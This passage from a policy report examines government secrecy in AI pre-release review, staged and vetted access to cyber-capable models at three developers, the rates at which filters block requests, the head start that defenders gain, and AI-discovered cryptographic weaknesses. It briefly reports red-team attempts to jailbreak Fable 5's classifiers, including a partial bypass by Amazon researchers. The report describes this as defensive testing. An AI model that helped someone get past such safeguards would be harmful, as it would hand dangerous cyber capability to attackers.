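These arguments are strong for the government's keeping the test tasks secret, but weaker for its keeping back a description of the threshold, since OpenAI publishes its definitions of "High" and "Critical" without revealing its private tests. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of AI with that of dual-use technologies under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls on goods such as sensors and lasers. The arrangement's public lists include technical performance limits,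 and governments have accepted the risk that manufacturers will design products to fall just outside them. There is almost no security argument for withholding the framework, which includes rules on confidentiality and the choice of partners.

Secrecy also affects competition, because a company invited to the briefings can find out early whether its next model is likely to be covered and plan its release accordingly, while a smaller rival has to guess. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The order disclaims any licensing power, but a voluntary review could work like a licence if customers or federal buyers came to expect it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, also objects to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook known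 only to the companies cannot protect the public.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets courts, journalists and independent experts look for mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's "Critical" level is above or below a classified government threshold.

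The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert who could catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which carry out technical work for government sponsors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure facilities and suitable staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

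This would add a second assessor while keeping the tasks and the threshold secret, so the usual argument for secrecy does not rule it out. But the assessors would be independent only of the companies, not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors these centres. Such an assessor would probably notice a faulty test, but might be slower to say that the threshold was in the wrong place or that the agency had an interest in keeping a model's abilities to itself. A second assessment would also take time, and the government has only 30 days.

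The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. One criterion might be whether an organisation maintains software that hospitals depend on. Publishing such criteria would reveal almost nothing to attackers and would make it harder to hand out early access as a favour. According to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr, the White House has already intervened in decisions about early access, asking OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with UK AISI until the United States had tested them.

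NIST may be a less neutral author of the criteria than the proposal assumes. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even so, published criteria would let a rejected hospital network or software company see which requirement it had failed.

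## How staged release works for models with cyber capability

Companies usually still sell models that they rate as dangerous in cyber security, but they limit the danger by deciding who can use a model, which requests it will answer and what records to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have combined these controls in different ways, and all three widened access to their strongest models during 2026.

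### What each control can stop

Withholding a model altogether prevents the most misuse, because outsiders can't use the model unless they steal it. It also keeps competitors from training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation, but defenders can't use the model either.

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. It then published larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview with that episode and suggests that both companies used safety worries as promotion. The important difference is that Anthropic can remove users from Mythos Preview, while OpenAI could not take back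 any version of GPT-2 it had published.

Vetting gives defenders access while keeping most other people out. Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record before admitting them to its programme for defenders, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what can count against an organisation: its main business is not defensive, Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, it operates somewhere that others could compel it to hand over access, or it works mainly for military, intelligence or police customers.

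Such checks should stop a stranger with a false name, but they are weaker against a dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's password, because the developer has vetted the organisation rather than the person typing. The programmes therefore have login rules. Google requires a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture, and requires partners to track how their staff use the model. Anthropic has given members of its basic tier until 15 December 2026 to adopt the same kind of login and give up API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Until then, the keys expire every seven days. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

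For everyone else, the developer refuses or reroutes risky requests. Anthropic's classifiers also block some answers that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this margin limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because someone who tricks the classifiers slightly should get only those probably harmless answers. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, since several weaker models could find the same ones.

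Filters block open requests for dangerous material and make it harder to get by other means, but a universal jailbreak would get past the margin and reach it. When Fable 5 came out, outside testers had found no such jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Some security experts still doubted that the safeguards were sufficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

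Vetted users still face some filters. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says that Anthropic blocks ransomware development and mass data theft without exception. Anthropic lifts blocks only for activities with a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a flaw to show that it is real.

Monitoring can catch an attack split into dozens of innocent-looking requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, logs each time staff look at it, and then deletes nearly all of it. The company can close an account or improve a filter after seeing a pattern, but the attack may be over by then. If a victim discovers an intrusion after two months, the relevant conversations may already have been deleted.

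Many businesses don't want another company to hold their data. Anthropic is building a system that monitors conversations automatically while they stay in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the verification programme can keep any exemption from data retention they already had. As a result, some of the users with the fewest filters also leave the fewest records, which is a weakness in an otherwise careful arrangement.

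### Anthropic's one model in two forms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access only through a defensive effort called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

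A week later, Anthropic changed the design by introducing two products built on the same underlying model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that sent requests about cyber security, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. The public has had access to some form of the model since Fable 5's release, except between 12 June and 1 July, when Anthropic suspended both products because of a US export-control order.

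The split let ordinary customers use a Mythos-class model for accounting or programming 63 days after Anthropic announced the first one. It also made public safety depend on the classifiers, because anyone who defeats them has access to Mythos 5.

On 6 October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier, and new organisations file one application and get the highest tier they qualify for. By late November, the newest releases were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were again two forms of one model.

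The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show how quickly a division between restricted and public models goes out of date. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. The public model was therefore stronger on this test, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that capability.

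### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began by vetting users rather than withholding the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to SecurityBrief UK, individuals could later verify their identity to get fewer interruptions from the safeguards, and users in higher tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber. That model refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software without the source code, which helps malware analysts.

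OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the rollout of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which began in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that only "critical cyber defenders" would get it at first. This restriction was much like Anthropic's, which, according to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, Altman had dismissed as "fear-based marketing" nine days earlier.

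OpenAI combined the two approaches for GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and vetted users can apply for fewer refusals through Daybreak, the company's suite of security products. As of 30 November, Daybreak had two approved tiers above the standard one. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers work such as malware analysis and checking fixes. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and research into new flaws.

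A user's tier has different effects on different models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra it does so only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. Blue has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra, where users need Red to get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so approved users have to turn them on for the work that needs them.

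This is a good way to handle models that improve every few months, because OpenAI can relax the rules for an older model once its abilities have become common, without relaxing them for the newest. The drawback is complexity, since a security team has to know which tier it has, which tier its organisation has, and what each allows on the model it wants to use.

### Google's two weeks for defenders

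Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google planned to use feedback from these early users to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, according to *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* (BOL News). It also took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access.

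The wider release came on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Among consumers, only paying subscribers got access, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Vetted defenders kept an advantage because Fairwind offers them a version of Argon with specialised cyber capabilities.

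Google also staged the release of the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon. Selected defenders got access on 28 October and the public on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). The first stage lasted 13 days for both models. Fairwind had over 650 partners by then, and KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists Fairwind's intended members as governments, national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms.

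The table compares the three arrangements as they stood in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky cyber work | Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests | Argon, which refuses requests that would help a cyber attack |
| What vetted users get | Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards | Fewer refusals on Astra, plus separate cyber models | Versions with specialised cyber capabilities |
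| Can individuals apply? | Yes, for the basic tier | Yes, for Daybreak Blue | The programme is for organisations |
| Can members serve outside customers? | Only through services that Anthropic has approved | Only through a separate partner programme | They may not share or sell access |

### What early users found and fixed

Early access has helped defenders find many flaws. Within eight weeks of Glasswing's launch, its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 each. Anthropic's examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. Google says Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. These claims come from companies with an interest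 in impressing customers, but a flaw that a maintainer has confirmed and patched is fairly solid evidence.

After someone finds a flaw, a person has to confirm that it is real, tell whoever maintains the software, write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish it. Users are protected only once they install the fix. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to search for flaws for only a few weeks before the April announcement, and by then maintainers had patched the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws and a set in Linux. For many others, Anthropic could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

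The best available count of fixes comes from a less capable model, the public Opus 4.8. Customers used Claude Security, a product built on that model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, according to CyberScoop. At that pace, patching 10,000 flaws would take 100 days, even if nobody found any more. The comparison is rough because the customers and the software differ, but it suggests that a stronger model can find flaws faster than people can fix them. CyberScoop also cites a joint report in which three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

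### How much legitimate work the filters block

Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure does not show what share of legitimate requests the safeguards block, because it counts sessions rather than requests, includes correct blocks, and covers many people who never ask about security or biology. If 4 per cent of sessions triggered the classifiers and 6 per cent concerned the subjects they cover, the average customer would notice nothing, but up to two-thirds of the sessions on those subjects would involve the weaker model.

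At the end of June, Anthropic made the filters stricter by adding a classifier against the technique that Amazon had found. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 offer a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their safeguards. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point loss is small, but it is an average over many kinds of science, and a security researcher who makes borderline requests all day would lose far more. The verification programmes exist for such people, and Anthropic aims to answer their applications within seven business days.

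### What a delay buys

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, which ends when attackers get a model about as capable. They may get one by defeating the safeguards on the public version, or another developer may release a comparable open-weight model.

Epoch AI puts the general lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at about four months, and UK AISI puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counted from April, these lags mean open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. These dates are rough because the lag depends on the task. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 had already taken over UK AISI's simulated company network once, but was still far behind the best closed models on ExploitBench. According to IDM, Anthropic said in June that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner".

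If the safeguards on the public version hold, defenders' head start lasts until open-weight models catch up. If the safeguards fail immediately, the head start ends when the restriction is lifted or when open-weight models catch up, whichever comes first. Keeping the restriction in place after open-weight models catch up therefore gains no further time against attackers who can run them.

Now take a flaw that defenders start looking for on the first day. Let d be the number of days needed to find it and publish a fix, and let h be the number of days in which half of the remaining vulnerable systems install that fix. When T is greater than d, the share of systems protected by the end of the head start is

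1 − 2^(−(T − d)/h)

If T is less than d, the share is zero. Patching speeds vary widely, so the table uses two assumed cases. The fast case might resemble a well-run product that prompts users to update, and the slow case might resemble equipment that a hospital can rarely switch off.

| Head start | Quick case: fix in 20 days, half of the rest updated every 30 days | Slow case: fix in 60 days, half of the rest updated every 90 days |
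|---|---|---|
| 13 days (Google's first stage) | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days (the most that Executive Order 14409 provides for) | 21% | 0% |
| 63 days (from Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 63% | 2% |
| 120 days (a lag of four months) | 90% | 37% |
| 210 days (a lag of seven months) | 99% | 69% |

On these assumptions, two weeks is too short to patch anything, and 30 days is not much better. The order's 30 days would help with patching only if officials also passed on what they found. A short first stage is still useful for testing safeguards, which is one of Google's stated purposes for it.

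Safeguards that last have a much larger effect than a longer first stage. With the same short restriction, Google's defenders get 13 days if attackers can defeat Argon's safeguards on the day of its public release, but four months or more if the safeguards hold until open-weight models catch up. In the quick case, 90 per cent of systems are safe by then. A developer choosing between another month of withholding and a much better classifier should generally choose the classifier.

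The formula is optimistic in some respects. Some systems never get updates, so the true share levels off below 100 per cent. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Users who are slow to update are then in more danger than before. Defenders also have far less time to fix a flaw they find on day 100 than one they find on day one.

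In another respect it may be too pessimistic, because restrictions can lengthen the lag. Competitors can't distil a model they can't query, and Fable 5's classifiers pass suspected distillation attempts to the weaker model. It is hard to say how much time this adds, since competitors can still copy other companies' models.

A new head start also begins with each new model. By the end of November, the head start over Mythos Preview had probably run out, but Mythos 5.2 was well ahead of that model. Tight limits on the newest models therefore make sense alongside looser limits on models that open-weight models have matched, which is roughly how OpenAI's tiers work.

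### Whether vetting favours large firms and US allies

The first organisations to get the strongest models were mostly rich and American. Nolan (2026) described the first users of Mythos Preview as a group of Big Tech and cybersecurity firms. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, reported that OpenAI's first named participants were more mixed and included security researchers and software security groups as well as large companies. But individuals still cannot apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two upper tiers, however skilled they are. This excludes people whom a company would struggle to check, but it also excludes some good defenders, because independent researchers find many serious flaws.

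The usual reply is that large firms write the software that everyone else runs. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a village clinic gets the fix in its next update without applying to a programme. AI companies also helped maintainers of free software, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It later set up a fund with another $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits.

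This reply works for shared software, but it doesn't cover a program that a regional hospital commissioned for itself or a common product that the hospital has set up badly. Small organisations usually pay a contractor to look after such software, and the rules on sharing access do the most harm here. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model on a customer's systems and hand over only a report or repaired code, but it does not yet review applications for products that customers operate themselves. OpenAI sends firms that serve outside customers to a partner programme. The caution is understandable, because a vetted firm that resells access has in effect taken over the vetting. Still, approving more contractors would probably help small hospitals more than opening another tier that they lack the staff to use.

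The preference for US allies is partly deliberate. When it announced Glasswing, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The company reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, and when Mythos 5 became available again in the summer, US organisations got it first. The June expansion of Glasswing did cover more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But both bodies consist largely of US allies, so their inclusion does little to answer the objection.

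There is a serious security argument for the preference. If a government can demand a bank's passwords, its hackers might use the bank's access to reach the model. But American firms are also subject to a government that has hackers, and the people the rule harms are mostly ordinary users of banks and hospitals. Banks and hospitals outside the programmes have to rely on public models with safeguards until an open-weight model catches up, and attackers can download that model the same day. These organisations therefore get no head start over attackers in securing software that only they use.

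Developers could reduce this unfairness without giving everyone access. A vetted organisation in an allied country could scan software for a hospital abroad and send back only the fixes, much as Anthropic's approved contractors do for their customers. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run large projects of this kind. If that body also handled admissions, applicants could go through one set of checks for all three developers.

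## Codebreaking discoveries made during testing

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. Vetting, filters and staged access limit who can use a model, but even withholding the model entirely cannot undo a discovery it has already made.

### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key in advance. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. The owner can also use the private key to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Signatures show that a website really belongs to a bank, or that a software update comes from its maker.

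Anyone could in principle calculate the private key from the public one, so security depends on that calculation taking too long. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on multiplication being easy to do and hard to reverse. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a minute with a pencil. Someone who has only 8,633 must try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and the first prime that works is 89, the 24th prime. RSA commonly uses numbers with 617 digits, and no published method lets ordinary computers factor them in a practical time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other system in wide use, relies on a different calculation that is also hard to reverse.

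Public-key encryption rests on the unproven assumption that these problems are hard, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. People trust it because mathematicians have tried to break it for decades without success. In 1994, however, Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve such problems far more efficiently. Nobody has built one that powerful yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted data now and read it once somebody does.

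Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with problems that seem hard even for quantum computers, and it runs on ordinary computers. NIST published its first standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes them efficient. Unstructured lattices are slower but give an attacker less to exploit.

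### What Anthropic published about lattices

Anthropic privately shared some results on lattices with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Rumours soon followed. On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new, independent panel of 21 researchers. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and many people feared that AI had broken the internet's encryption.

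The four papers that Anthropic released the next day did not do this. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA *asymptotically* faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough, which may be far larger than anyone needs. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 100√n. The new attack is faster only when n exceeds 10,000. At n = 1,000, it takes about 2³¹⁶² steps, while the old one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Anthropic described the same pattern in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), saying that its method is "dramatically slower" than existing ones at real key sizes.

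The review group agreed that the standards were safe for now. Researchers who had read the paper told NPR that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) instead gives a 302-digit number of operations. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, both figures probably come from one estimate, and one of the outlets may have misunderstood what it counts. Either requirement is too large for anyone to run the attack.

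The result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether improvements could ever threaten the actual standards. The papers are public, so anyone with the training can investigate that question.

### Two official warnings and a joint statement

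On 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly denied that AI's latest progress posed an "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

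Both statements can be true, because a threat can be serious and still be years away. The joint wording also allows for an attack that is possible today against a few targets. Officials who know that replacing encryption takes years have to warn people well before an emergency. Still, the timing was confusing, because the lattice papers were two days old and it was natural to assume that the NSA meant those. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gave them as an example of the advances behind the warning.

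OpenAI and Anthropic clarified on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The government had been referring to these discoveries, which are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

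| | The lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not disclosed |
| Cost of an attack | Far out of reach | Not disclosed |
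| Can outsiders check the work? | Yes | No |

The companies have not named the affected systems. They are probably RSA, elliptic curves or both, because the post-quantum standards replace those. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him, and that he told people to assume anything using either system was affected. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the investor Nic Carter speculated that a laboratory might have found a faster way to attack these systems with ordinary computers.

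The most important detail the companies have left out is whether the attack works on an ordinary computer. If it still needs a quantum computer, the discovery brings an expected danger closer, but otherwise the danger could arrive without any new machine. Even an attack that works on an ordinary computer could be too slow to use. Cutting a calculation from a billion billion years to a million years would astonish cryptographers but wouldn't help a thief. The companies also haven't said whether they found the same weakness.

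### What this does to the screening sequence

The five-step screening sequence is based on the assumption that the harm would come from what users do with the model. In this case, the harmful product appeared during testing. Testers can reset a simulated network, but even if both companies deleted their models, the ciphers' weaknesses would still exist and some of the companies' researchers would still know about them.

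Restricting the models is still worthwhile because it makes the work harder for others to repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards also cover internal models, which is sensible because employees have the earliest access to the strongest models. The companies have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

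How much time these measures gain depends on when somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, which suggests that luck played only a small part, if the weaknesses were similar. An earlier case also suggests this. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had studied HAWK for over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in lattices, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes a second team that used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

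RSA and elliptic curves have withstood far more scrutiny than HAWK received, so the comparison between them is limited. But many governments and criminal groups can afford $100,000, and open-weight models are months behind the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

Stealing a codebreaking discovery could be quicker than making it independently. A mathematical idea may also be easier to steal than a model, since it may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory, while a model's parameters fill an enormous file. According to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek news site newsit.gr, both companies are at or slightly below the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, they can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states, which now know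 that the discoveries exist.

Before testing for codebreaking, a company should therefore decide who may see a successful result, where to store it, whom to tell and who will check it. Executive Order 14409 offers little help because its 30 days of government access come shortly before release to trusted partners, and these discoveries came during internal testing. The companies say they reported the discoveries promptly anyway.

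### Replacing the world's encryption

The remedy is to stop using the weak systems, and this is going well for web traffic. In 2025, post-quantum encryption protected over 35 per cent of human web traffic at Cloudflare, according to the company's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). By December 2026, the figure was 73 per cent, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. These figures cover one company's traffic and measure only whether connections are secret. Post-quantum signatures require separate work, which Cloudflare was only beginning to push in 2025.

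Equipment is harder to fix than browsers because many devices check a signature before they run new software, and the part that checks it may be built into a chip. The NSA warned that some of this equipment will be difficult or impossible to update and may need replacing. In the meantime, operators should isolate and monitor equipment they cannot fix.

A simple sum shows why the work is urgent even if an attack is far off. Let M be the number of years an organisation needs to finish migrating, S the number of years its data must stay secret, and A the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. Some of its data is at risk when

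M + S > A

Suppose a hospital needs four years to migrate and its patients' records must stay private for 30. The last records it sends under the old system will need protection until 34 years from now, so an attack in 2050 would expose them if someone had kept a copy. Migration cannot protect data that eavesdroppers have already collected, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting it. Forging a signature, by contrast, requires the attack to arrive while people still rely on the key, which could be decades for a controller in a power station.

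The official targets vary by system. The table combines dates from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* and Infosecurity Magazine with the two companies' dates.

| Systems | Target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US national security systems | New commercial purchases must comply from 2027; old equipment that cannot comply goes by 2030 |
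| Most important systems of US federal agencies | Key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |
| Large British organisations | Plan by 2028, completion by 2035 |

ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the start of 2031 as the goal for both the United States and Britain. This matches the American date for key agreement but not the British timetable, so either Britain has moved its date or the goal covers only part of the work.

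OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to migrate several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Because the two companies know what the weaknesses are, other organisations may reasonably give this change more weight than the reassurance that came with it. They could also read too much into it, because OpenAI and Anthropic are prime targets for espionage, have excellent engineers and do not run old infrastructure such as decades-old power stations.

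Moving everyone to one family of mathematics is also risky when Anthropic has just become less sure of it. A hybrid scheme reduces the risk by combining two systems so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing over some period, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. But a common hybrid pairs lattices with elliptic curves. If the undisclosed weaknesses make elliptic curves easy to break, that hybrid is only as strong as its lattice half.

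The review group asked NIST to prioritise more varied systems even if they are less efficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group also wants organisations to be able to swap algorithms quickly. Neither recommendation is a reason to delay replacing RSA, because breaking RSA would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new lattice attack requires. RSA may also now have another weakness.

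### Why this differs from a software flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. According to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, an AI scan in October found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, and the developers released patches before the public heard about it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a similar disclosure for HAWK. The company told the designers in June and coordinated its publication with a notice to NIST's public mailing list. The next day, the designers withdrew the scheme, which had no users to protect because it was still a candidate.

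If the undisclosed weaknesses are in RSA or elliptic curves, there is no single maker to tell. Thousands of organisations have to act, and nobody can ask them to without also alerting attackers. Attackers can get clues from a software patch too, but by then the fix exists and most users can install it in a few clicks. Mathematicians who see advice to abandon a type of encryption learn where to look for a weakness years before many users can switch.

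The delay would also have to last much longer than usual. The method would have to stay secret until every user had migrated, in the 2030s. During that time staff would change, people might try to steal the method, and rivals might discover it themselves. Secrecy can protect the start of the migration, when the most important systems change over, but organisations should plan as though the method will get out before the migration is finished.

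Telling the government first also has a drawback in this case. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could exploit a weakness that others have not fixed. Its public call to migrate is reassuring because it works against that interest. But the companies said they had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and they mentioned no other government. A hospital in Kenya uses the same encryption but had no one representing it in those discussions.

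### Secrecy or open research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in defence of testing their models' codebreaking abilities. She is probably right, but the timing of the discoveries also matters. If a company finds an attack two years before anyone else would have, defenders gain two years of warning. But if a spy then steals the attack, an adversary also gets it two years early, while most old equipment is still in service. The argument for testing therefore depends partly on how well the company keeps secrets.

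Her argument also doesn't settle how much to publish. A company can look for weaknesses and withhold the method, as these two have done. The usual objection is that cryptography becomes trustworthy through public attempts to break it, and that public checking catches mistakes. For example, on 31 July a researcher named Simon posted a result that, if correct, would have undermined ML-KEM and ML-DSA against quantum computers. Three others refuted it on 15 August, according to Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing encryption. Checking AI's work can be slow even for insiders. Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that the method was correct.

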